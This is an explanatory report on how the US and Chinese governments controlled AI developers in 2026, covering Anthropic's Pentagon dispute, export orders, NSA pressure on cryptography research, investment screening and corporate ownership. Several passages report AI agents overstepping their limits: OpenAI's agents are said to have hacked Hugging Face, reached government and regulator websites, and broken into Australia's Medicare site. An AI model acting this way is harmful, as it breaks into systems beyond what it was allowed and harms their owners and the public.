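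On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November. That day, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, though, and full-court rehearings are rare. The government had also appealed against Lin's first order, from March, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled.

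For now, each side has part of what it wanted. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own information systems, including the parts that contractors build, and has OpenAI as a supplier. Anthropic kept both restrictions, and Lin's ruling protects its sales to other agencies and its ordinary business with defence contractors. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, Reuters reports. The company still went ahead with its share offering later in the year.

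On the four-part test, Anthropic's refusal is the clearest evidence so far of an AI developer's independence, because the company denied its own government something it badly wanted and kept refusing after being penalized. The refusal had little effect on the state, much as when Google left Project Maven. Survival is harder to judge, since much of Anthropic's freedom depends on a court order that a higher court could still overturn.

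### Why a threat can outweigh a contract

In economics, a party's outside option is what it gets if negotiations fail. A party with a good outside option can hold out for better terms. A government can improve its own outside option by finding another supplier, and worsen the company's by threatening a penalty.

Suppose a contract would bring an AI developer $50 million in profit, but dropping its restrictions would cost it $300 million because some engineers would resign and some customers would leave. Accepting the government's terms would leave the developer $250 million worse off, so it would refuse if the only consequence were losing the contract.

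Now suppose the government threatens a penalty that would destroy $3 billion of the developer's other business. Giving in would mean a certain loss of $250 million, while refusing would risk a loss of $3 billion. The developer does better by giving in if it thinks the chance of the penalty is above about 8 percent (250 divided by 3,000).

| Developer's choice (invented numbers) | Expected result ($ million) |
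|---|---|
| Accept the terms | −250 |
| Refuse, with no penalty | 0 |
| Refuse, with a 10 percent chance of the full penalty | −300 |
| Refuse, with the full penalty certain | −3,000 |
| Refuse, after courts limit the penalty to $200 million of defence work | −200 |

The size of the contract has little effect, since doubling its profit to $100 million would lower the threshold only from about 8 percent to about 7 percent. A court ruling that confines the penalty to defence work, however, makes refusal the better choice again.

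Anthropic's real position was similarly lopsided. The agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, and Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm before Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. Anthropic refused knowing most of this, so it must have put a very high value on the two restrictions, expected to win in court, or doubted that Hegseth would go so far. The example also leaves out a good reason to refuse, since a developer that gives in once can expect further demands.

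The same method helps explain why the Pentagon fought so hard over two uses. Suppose Claude is worth $500 million to the Pentagon without restrictions and $450 million with them, while an unrestricted rival is worth $420 million. The Pentagon should then keep Claude and accept the restrictions. But if backing down would encourage other suppliers to demand their own restrictions, at a cost of $100 million, restricted Claude is worth only $350 million and the Pentagon should switch to the rival. Lin found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, which fits this explanation.

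If the rival were worth only $300 million, the Pentagon would do better to concede. OpenAI's agreement therefore weakened Anthropic's position, whatever safeguards it contained. Developers could bargain much more effectively if they all refused the same uses, though an agreement among competitors to do so might break antitrust law. The model also suggests that the Pentagon lost some leverage by waiting, the reverse of the obsolescing bargain, because by 2026 it used Claude so widely that it needed six months to remove it.

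### The June export order

On 12 June 2026 the government placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order led to a worldwide shutdown of both. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

Export controls are awkward to apply to a model used over the internet. Unlike an exported chip, the model can stay on a server in the United States while a customer in Paris uses it. American rules can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. A developer often doesn't know its users' nationalities, and many of its engineers may be foreign. Switching the model off for everyone, including Americans, may be the only safe way to comply quickly.

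An export order lets a government act against a developer faster than a supply chain designation does. Judge Lin suspended the February measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is quick for a court, and the June controls lasted 18 days, just one day longer. A developer would also have fewer grounds to sue over an export order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main export control law, exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which was the basis for several of Anthropic's successful claims against the designation. A developer could still bring constitutional claims, but these are usually harder to win.

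In the bargaining model, an export order counts as a penalty already in effect. If the two AI models earned $20 million a day (another invented number), by the thirteenth day a shutdown would have cost the developer more than the $250 million it would lose by giving in. The developer could hardly defy the order, because the cloud companies that host its models have to obey the same law.

Anthropic was free to sell both models again after the episode. The government showed that it could take some of the world's most advanced AI off the market without asking a judge, and it kept that power after lifting the controls. But using that power also worked against Washington's interests, because a worldwide shutdown hurts American businesses and gives foreign governments a reason to look for AI that the United States can't switch off.

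### The request to pause cryptography research

Cryptography is the mathematics of the codes that protect messages, bank payments and software updates. In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses to the government and did not consider them an immediate threat to the public.

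By then the press was reporting that the government had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the first account, which said that the NSA, America's main code-breaking agency, had made the request weeks earlier and wanted further work limited to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report, added that Google had paused too. According to its sources, Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had nearly stopped in November.

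Nobody has confirmed the request on the record. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported it but said it was unclear whether every company had complied. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Still, three news organisations reported the request from their own sources, and the companies did not deny it in the joint statement they issued two days after the first report.

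The statement didn't announce a pause either. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and begun adding safeguards to stop the models from helping develop new attacks. But they also defended the research, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. OpenAI's Sam Altman sounded more accommodating on a podcast the next day, when he said the government was right to make the decisions about code-breaking research.

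It's hard to tell whether the companies were obeying or agreeing. They had good reason to be careful, since anyone who stole a method for breaking common codes could do enormous damage. But they also had reason to please the NSA. VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models much more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. A developer that wants approval for its next model will find it hard to refuse a request from the same government, especially after what happened to Anthropic in February.

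The NSA had tried to restrain cryptographers before. In 1977 one of its employees, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society of engineers that publishing research on codes could break arms export rules. The Stanford cryptographer Martin Hellman went ahead with a conference that autumn, where he presented two students' papers himself because the university's lawyers thought they could defend a professor more easily than a student. The next year the government put a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, but withdrew the order after protests.

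The NSA then tried persuasion. From 1981, researchers could send it their papers before publication, and it could suggest changes but not require them. Academic cryptography flourished anyway. In the 1990s the government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption, but also failed.

AI companies are easier to restrain than Hellman and his fellow professors were. Academics build their careers on publishing, and the government had little to threaten them with except prosecution. AI developers already keep much of their research secret, and they depend on the government for contracts, export permission and, it seems, approval of new models. The reason for restraint is also better this time. Hellman and his colleagues were designing codes that would protect people, including from the NSA, while the AI developers have found ways to weaken codes that people already rely on.

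The government seems to have got most of what it wanted, including early knowledge of the weaknesses and a say in when the public would hear of them. The companies got a public warning urging everyone to move to newer cryptography, which they strongly supported. They also avoided a formal order, though they may not for long. Geo News reports that the NSA has shown them draft rules requiring security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, and that it wants to be the first to see any important code-breaking result. Clearances are mostly for citizens, so the companies would have to seek exemptions for their foreign experts or move those experts to other work.

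Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, thinks the effort is bound to fail because foreign developers will do the research that Americans can't. One of Reuters' sources similarly said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. But intelligence officials also feared that China could steal the American results, in which case continuing the research might help China more than pausing it. Which danger is greater depends largely on how well the companies protect their secrets, and VandeHei notes that they oversee their own security.

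## How do the United States and China control their AI companies?

The US government used procurement and export laws against Anthropic in 2026 because Congress had never passed a law for controlling AI developers. China has had rules for AI services since 2023, and its ruling Communist Party has older ways of influencing private companies. Political scientists usually describe the two countries with labels that don't fit AI very well. They call the United States a liberal market economy, where companies may do whatever the law doesn't forbid, and China state capitalist, because the state directs companies through ownership, party organisation or political pressure.

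| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the market | No federal licence or registration | Registration of AI services for the public |
| Approving a release | Voluntary testing, though officials have delayed releases | Security assessment, mainly of content |
| Outsiders inside the company | Private auditors, due by the end of 2026 | Party organisations and a few state-appointed directors |
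| State shareholdings | About 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, acquired in 2025 | State funds, and 1 percent "golden shares" in some internet companies |
| Punishing dissent | Lost contracts and export orders, which companies can challenge in court | Cancelled share offerings, fines and forced restructuring |
| Leaving | Mostly free, within export rules | Reported travel limits and reviews of foreign takeovers |

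### Registering an AI service in China

An American company can launch a chatbot without telling anyone in the federal government. In China, a company has to register a generative AI service before offering it to the public if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which covers almost any popular chatbot. The company submits a security assessment to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and officials may test the model and ask for changes before launch. By the end of 2024, companies had registered 302 services.

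A 2024 technical standard explains what the assessment measures. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, starting with threats to "core socialist values" such as calls to overthrow the government. At least 90 percent of the model's answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. This second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by having the model refuse to discuss politics.

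China's registration rules don't apply to research or to models that a company only uses internally. A developer could therefore run its best unreleased model for months without registering it. The government has published a safety framework that discusses people losing control of AI, but it is guidance, not law. China's binding rules are much stricter about what a chatbot tells the public than about what an unreleased model might do inside a company.

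### How voluntary is American testing?

American officials have worried more about hacking than about political content. In May 2026 President Trump was about to sign a broad order on AI and cybersecurity, but he postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. He signed a narrower version on 2 June (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

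The order told the Treasury and two security agencies to design a secret test of AI models' hacking abilities, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The order forbids agencies to turn this process into a compulsory licence, according to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*.

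Officials began controlling releases before this system existed. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of customers at the government's request. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent officials the names of possible customers and the officials responded. About 20 organisations got access this way. The Commerce Department's testing centre then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent experts to Washington to answer its questions. By 8 July the department had cleared a wide release, according to *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026).

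OpenAI said the limits were a response to a request and that such a process should not "become the long-term default". But the export order against Anthropic was only two weeks old, so OpenAI had good reason to agree and may not have felt free to refuse. When the Commerce Department lifted that order, it required Anthropic to cooperate on future models and kept the right to reimpose the controls (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

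The White House finished its voluntary system for testing AI models in August, after months of consultation with the companies. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the system covers closed models but, for the time being, not open weights models. It also cites Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, who calls the arrangement "soft compliance" and thinks companies have no real room to refuse once the White House sees a security risk. The government showed the details to the companies but had not published them as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

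Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, calls this an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. That seems a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6, although the restrictions were brief. China is more open about its standards than the United States. The US threshold for a covered frontier model is secret, while a Chinese developer can look up the pass mark for its chatbot, though officials may ask for more.

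### Party committees and golden shares

The Chinese Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organisation in any workplace with at least three party members, and Chinese law requires companies to support the organisation's activities. By the official count, 73 percent of private companies had one at the end of 2017. In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In a private company, it usually has no formal vote, but it recruits members, runs political study sessions and gives officials a source of information about the company. Having a party committee is therefore weak evidence that officials make a private company's everyday decisions, but the committee makes officials less likely to be surprised by what the company does.

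Golden shares are a more direct form of control. A state fund buys a small stake, often 1 percent, and gets rights that an ordinary investor with the same stake would not have. In 2021 a company owned by state bodies bought 1 percent of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, which makes TikTok and the chatbot Doubao. The stake let it appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. State investors have bought similar stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and in the social network Weibo.

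The government took these shares mostly to influence news and video. They don't show that the state chooses how ByteDance trains its models. But a government-appointed director can ask for documents and object to plans early, while an American official usually has to wait for a developer to share information.

### The September pledge and the task force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a pledge at the White House. It followed a series of incidents that had alarmed the public, including one in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The companies promised to control their models better during development, put staff in charge of preventing unintended break-ins, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee read the auditor's reports.

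Trump called the pledge "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that no one announced any means of enforcing it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already doing some of what they promised. Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the audits. The auditors report to the boards of the companies that pay them, unlike a Chinese party secretary, who answers to the party outside the company.

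The government added some pressure in October by creating a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The task force started work on a 120-day timetable and told developers to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

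Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies agreed in December to hire their auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The pledge became more specific within ten weeks. It still has no penalty for missing a deadline, though after the events of February and June no developer can be sure it could miss one without consequences.

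### Government stakes in American chip companies

The US government has taken an ownership stake in the chip industry rather than in AI developers. In August 2025 it converted $8.9 billion in subsidies for Intel, most of them for building factories, into about 10 percent of the company's shares. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The stake gives the government a financial interest in Intel but much less formal influence than the Chinese state has over a ByteDance subsidiary through a 1 percent stake.

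That same month Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China, in return for export licences. In December 2025 Trump announced that the government would take a 25 percent share for the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip.

Critics said the 15 percent deal looked like a tax on exports, which the US Constitution forbids. Taking a share of the revenue also gives the government a financial incentive to grant licences, even though export controls are supposed to keep dangerous technology from a rival.

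The closest American equivalent to a golden share is in the steel industry. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the US government received a single "golden share" that lets the president veto decisions such as moving the company's headquarters. The arrangement isn't specific to steel, so a president could ask for the same thing from an AI developer that needed a permit or a rescue.

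### What happened to Jack Ma

In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, complained in a speech in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a "pawnshop mentality" and that regulators were holding back innovation. His payments company, Ant Group, was about to sell shares worth around $37 billion, the largest offering planned up to then. Ten days after the speech, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the offering. Ma disappeared from public view for about three months.

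In April 2021 China's competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for forcing merchants to sell only on its sites. Regulators also made Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, restructure. Jack Ma, who founded both companies, gave up control of Ant in 2023, cutting his share of the votes from more than half to about 6 percent.

The regulators also had good reason to worry about Ant, which arranged enormous amounts of consumer credit but kept only about 2 percent of it on its own books. Banks would have borne most of the losses if borrowers had stopped paying. The timing suggests that the speech prompted the punishment, but a government concerned only with financial risk might eventually have acted against Ant too.

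The US government had a similar mix of motives in its dispute with Anthropic, but Anthropic could sue, and it kept criticising the government during the case. Ant had no realistic prospect of doing the same, because Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party. No Chinese AI developer is known to have refused its government as publicly as Anthropic did.

The Chinese government also forgives companies when it needs them. In February 2025 Ma sat in the front row when President Xi Jinping met business leaders, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. A week later Alibaba said it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years.

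Staff can be punished for dissent too, and in the United States employers usually decide this. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026, and that one of them believed the reason was putting safety before the company's near-term interests. That explanation is only one side's account. The case matters for control of AI because a government that relies on developers for information also relies on their staff being willing to report problems.

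### Can a Chinese developer refuse the military?

China's policy of military-civil fusion aims to remove the barriers between civilian and military industry so that the armed forces can use technology developed by private companies and universities. Segal describes it as a comprehensive plan that speeds the flow of technologies like AI to the Chinese army. A 2017 law also requires organisations and citizens to assist the intelligence services. A Chinese company that tried to impose Anthropic's two restrictions would have much less legal protection.

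The policy has been hard to carry out. State-owned arms makers have long dominated military contracts, and private companies have struggled with secrecy rules and closed bidding. A senior American official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military, citing procurement records among other evidence. But the military can download DeepSeek's open weights models like anyone else, so its use of them doesn't show that the company cooperated. DeepSeek couldn't stop the military from using those models even if it wanted to.

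### Who can leave?

In early 2025, journalists reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some researchers' passports, and that Chinese officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs not to visit the United States. The officials apparently feared that travellers would reveal secrets or be detained. They may also have feared that travellers would not return, since by Segal's figures China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers, while the United States attracts the best ones.

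China may still regulate an AI company that has moved abroad. Manus, which makes AI agents, moved from China to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. Within weeks, China's commerce ministry began examining whether the deal complied with Chinese technology export rules.

American researchers can generally change employers or go abroad, but since October 2022, US citizens and permanent residents have needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. Some quit their jobs there as a result. This rule is narrower than an employer holding a researcher's passport, which restricts all foreign travel, including holidays, rather than one kind of work in one country.

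### Do the labels still fit?

The US government has adopted some methods of state capitalism. It owns part of a chipmaker, takes a share of sales to China, has approved a developer's customers by name, and has put an intelligence chief in charge of overseeing the industry. This much discretion could help politically connected companies and hurt critics.

But companies have shaped much of this policy. Technology leaders reportedly helped narrow the May order, and the pledge covered several things that developers already did. According to Görgen, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning their own standards body since July. Under state capitalism, the state directs companies, but in the United States it is often hard to tell who is directing whom. This is closer to the fusion of corporate and state power that Bremmer described in 2025.

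The label fits China better, though its companies still pursue their own goals. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, whose profits paid for its early research, and officials seem to have courted it only after its models became famous. In 2025 DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, as officials wanted, but went back to Nvidia's after technical failures. Chinese developers have also cut prices sharply to take customers from one another, while the government was campaigning against destructive price wars in other industries.

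Releasing open weights also helps a company with few chips attract users and engineers. The Chinese government supports the practice for now. If it changed its policy, it could stop future releases but couldn't recall models that people had already downloaded.

### Which system controls frontier AI better?

The main argument for China's system is that it can make companies obey. Regulators stopped the Ant offering within days, and no court delayed them. Chinese developers can't spend millions of dollars to defeat a legislator who wants to regulate them. If Chinese leaders decided AI was advancing too quickly, they could probably order every large developer to slow down at once, whereas an American president would need new legislation or an aggressive reading of existing laws.

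There is little sign that Beijing wants to stop its AI companies for the sake of safety. A national plan from August 2025 calls for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027. The power to stop companies does little for safety if the government is urging them on, and so far the party has mainly used its power over AI to control what people read.

The US government estimates that American AI is about eight months ahead of DeepSeek. Supporters of the American system can cite this lead, but it is poor evidence about how companies should be governed, because American export controls have also limited China's supply of chips. Segal warns that if the US government oversteps with the developers, it would slow innovation and make foreign customers trust American technology less.

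A better argument for the American system is that outsiders can expose mistakes. Transluce, an independent research laboratory, discovered that OpenAI's agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the financial markets regulator. OpenAI had missed this. Newspapers then published warnings from OpenAI staff that the company had not monitored its models properly. Chinese researchers and journalists would take a much greater risk by embarrassing a company that the party favours, so a low number of known incidents in China could mean either that few happened or that few were reported.

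However, exposure often comes late. OpenAI learned in August 2026 that one of its agents had broken into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health system, but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Six days later, ARI (2026) and other campaign organisations wrote to the Senate that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". The Australian case supports their point, and the pledge that followed would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia any sooner.

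China probably controls its AI companies more firmly, while the United States is more likely to discover its companies' mistakes. Neither country has shown that it can reliably supervise a powerful model before release, when only the developer's staff are using it.

### The bills before Congress

Three bills in December 2026 would give the US government more formal control. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

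Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would in effect turn the administration's current practice into law, which could be better for both companies and the public if it came with published criteria and a right of appeal. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least demanding proposal and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both bills would rely on independent organisations to check the models.

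The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before staff could use them. The regulator could also make a company limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and keep people meaningfully involved in AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against others. The bill's sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and a discussion draft in December.

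Somewhat like a Chinese party committee, government evaluators would learn about a company's plans early. But Congress would define their job in a public law, and a company could challenge them in court. Of the three bills, only this one would give officials regular access to models that a developer never intends to sell.

Duball reported in September that Trump still opposed federal legislation, so he might veto a bill even if it passed both houses. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately under the SAFE AI Act, but most of the act would take effect only 18 months after it became law. If that happened in January 2027, the evaluators might not start work until the summer of 2028.

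## Who owns the AI developers, and where do their loyalties lie?

The bills before Congress would give officials a formal say in how AI developers behave. Investors already have some influence over developers, and some of those investors are foreign governments. Frontier AI costs so much to develop that American companies have raised money from state funds in Singapore, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

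Shares give an investor a claim on profits, but they may carry no votes. Some investors can choose a director or see non-public technical information. A government can gain influence without owning shares if a developer relies on data centres in its territory, as OpenAI may come to rely on the site that it and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi.

### What do foreign investors hold?

SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, has the largest known foreign stake in a leading American developer. In February 2026 it agreed to put another $30 billion into OpenAI, which would bring its total to $64.6 billion and its share of the company to about 13 percent. SoftBank is a private company, but most of the other large foreign investors belong to governments.

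| Investor | Developer | Known holding |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank (Japan) | OpenAI | About 13 percent |
| GIC (Singapore) | Anthropic | About 1 percent |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | xAI, now part of SpaceX | About 0.25 percent of the merged company |
| MGX (United Arab Emirates) | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | No reliable public figure |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic and xAI | No reliable public figure |

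GIC manages Singapore's foreign reserves. It put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic over three funding rounds, and its stake was worth about $15 billion when the company went public in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *GIC Plans to Stay Invested in Anthropic After Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The offering valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026). GIC therefore owns only about 1 percent of the company, although CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026) ranks it among the largest investors.

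Humain, owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, invested $3 billion in xAI and described itself as a significant minority shareholder. SpaceX and xAI merged the same month at a combined value of about $1.25 trillion, which left Humain with a tiny fraction of the new company.

Stock market filings don't have to name every large investor. Anthropic had to publish a disclosure document, the Form S-1, before its share sale, but American rules require a company to name an outside investor only if that investor owns more than 5 percent of a class of voting shares. For Anthropic that is a stake of roughly $50 billion, so a foreign government could own $40 billion worth without being named.

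### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

Anthropic used to be more selective about foreign investment. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, Anthropic reportedly ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. A company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, bought about $500 million of the shares.

In July 2025 WIRED obtained a memo in which Dario Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators and said he wasn't thrilled about it, but he wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He thought that the Gulf had $100 billion or more to invest and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of that money.

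Amodei distinguished taking Gulf money from building large data centres in the Gulf. He still opposed the data centres because they could put powerful AI within reach of authoritarian governments. He wanted investors to get a return but no control. But he acknowledged that an investor who might contribute to the next funding round has some "soft power" over a company that wants the money. He proposed to see how much Anthropic could raise without making concessions, and to refuse if investors asked for them.

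Qatar's fund invested that September. There is no public evidence that it or any other Gulf investor has changed Anthropic's policies, though a company that softened its position to please a future investor would be unlikely to disclose it.

The share sale probably reduced this soft power, because Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from it (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). But the company has committed to spending roughly $900 billion over the coming years, nearly all of it on computing. Unless its revenue grows very quickly, it will need outside money again.

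### How does CFIUS review a foreign investment?

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of government departments, led by the Treasury, that screens foreign investments for security risks. It can examine any deal that would give a foreign investor control of an American business. Since 2018 it has also been able to examine smaller investments in sensitive businesses, such as those that make export-controlled technology or hold sensitive data on Americans. Frontier AI developers probably count as sensitive businesses.

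A review goes through these steps:

1. **Filing.** The companies send CFIUS a short declaration or a full notice. This is usually voluntary. They must file if, for example, an investor that is at least 49 percent owned by a foreign government gets 25 percent or more of the votes in a sensitive business.
2. **First review.** CFIUS has 30 days to assess a declaration, or 45 days to review a notice.
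3. **Investigation.** If it still has concerns about a notice, it can investigate for another 45 days, with 15 more in extraordinary circumstances.
4. **Conditions.** It can approve the deal on terms, for instance that the investor never sees the company's technical information.
5. **Decision.** If no terms would be enough, the president has 15 days to decide whether to block the deal. Courts can check that the companies got a fair process, but they can't overrule the president's judgement about security.

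Companies that skip the voluntary filing take a risk, because CFIUS can open a review years after a deal closes and make the investor sell.

A passive stake can escape review. An investor with no more than 10 percent of the votes doesn't count as having control if it holds the shares purely as an investment. CFIUS then has no authority over the deal unless the investor also gets a board or observer seat, access to non-public technical information, or a say in decisions about sensitive technology. A Gulf fund that got none of these rights could therefore buy 8 percent of Anthropic, worth about $120 billion at the offering price, without coming under CFIUS's authority.

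The rules deal reasonably well with spying and formal control, but they don't cover the soft power that Amodei described. An investor can have this power without any contractual right to it, as long as someone at the company wants more of the investor's money.

### US limits on investing in Chinese AI

Since January 2025, a newer programme has barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop AI for military, intelligence or mass surveillance use, or that train a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Americans must report other investments to the Treasury if the Chinese company trains a model with more than 10²³ operations.

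The computing used to train a language model is roughly six times the number of parameters (adjustable values) active at each step, multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

The model that made DeepSeek's reputation reached only a third of the threshold for the ban on American investment. Americans could therefore have legally invested in DeepSeek as long as they reported the investment, unless the company intended the model for a forbidden use. The rules also exempt most publicly traded shares, so Americans can still buy stock in Alibaba. Congress put the programme into law in December 2025 and gave the Treasury until March 2027 to write new rules.

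Investors in American developers face risks from the rivalry with China beyond investment limits. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) lists warnings from Anthropic's S-1 that Washington could stop the company from serving customers linked to China, and that Beijing could respond by restricting access to American models.

### Can a company change its nationality?

Manus, an AI agent maker that moved from China to Singapore, tried to switch sides in this rivalry. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In 2025 the American investment firm Benchmark led a funding round that valued the company at about $500 million, and the US Treasury reportedly asked whether the new investment rules applied. That summer it became a Singaporean company and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*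 (2026).

Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for more than $2 billion. China's government reviewed the deal and reportedly barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country. In spring 2026, it ordered the companies to undo the purchase on national security grounds. Meta complied, though it had maintained that the deal was legal (ChinaTechNews, *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026).

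Separating the companies took months. In June, Meta cut Manus off from its data systems and told its own staff to phase out Manus's products, while Manus's founders looked for $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). In August, Manus told some users that it would delete everything they had created since the acquisition. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reports that by September the company was independent again under its original founders. Its ownership was still unsettled, and the Chinese technology company Tencent was in talks to become its largest shareholder, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026).

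Manus had changed its headquarters and legal address, but Beijing still had power over its founders and claimed authority over technology they had developed in China. Beijing may also have had power over Meta, which earned about $18 billion from Chinese advertisers in 2024. Meta has not explained how much this influenced its decision.

The United States has also undone completed deals. In 2019 CFIUS told the Chinese company Kunlun to sell the dating app Grindr because of the personal data the app held. But Grindr was an American business, whereas China reversed an American company's purchase of Manus, a Singaporean one. Manus was small and its founders were Chinese citizens, so a larger company with non-Chinese founders might have had a better chance of keeping its deal.

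### Who has the votes at Anthropic?

Technology founders often keep control after selling most of their company. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of Meta's shares but has 61 percent of the votes, as Porcaro notes. Anthropic went further and separated financial stakes from votes almost completely. It has five classes of shares and sold only one of them to the public.

| Class | Holder | Claim on profits? | Votes |
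|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other ordinary investors | Yes | Share 49.9 percent of the general vote |
| N | Mostly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | Almost none |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | No | 50.1 percent of the general vote |
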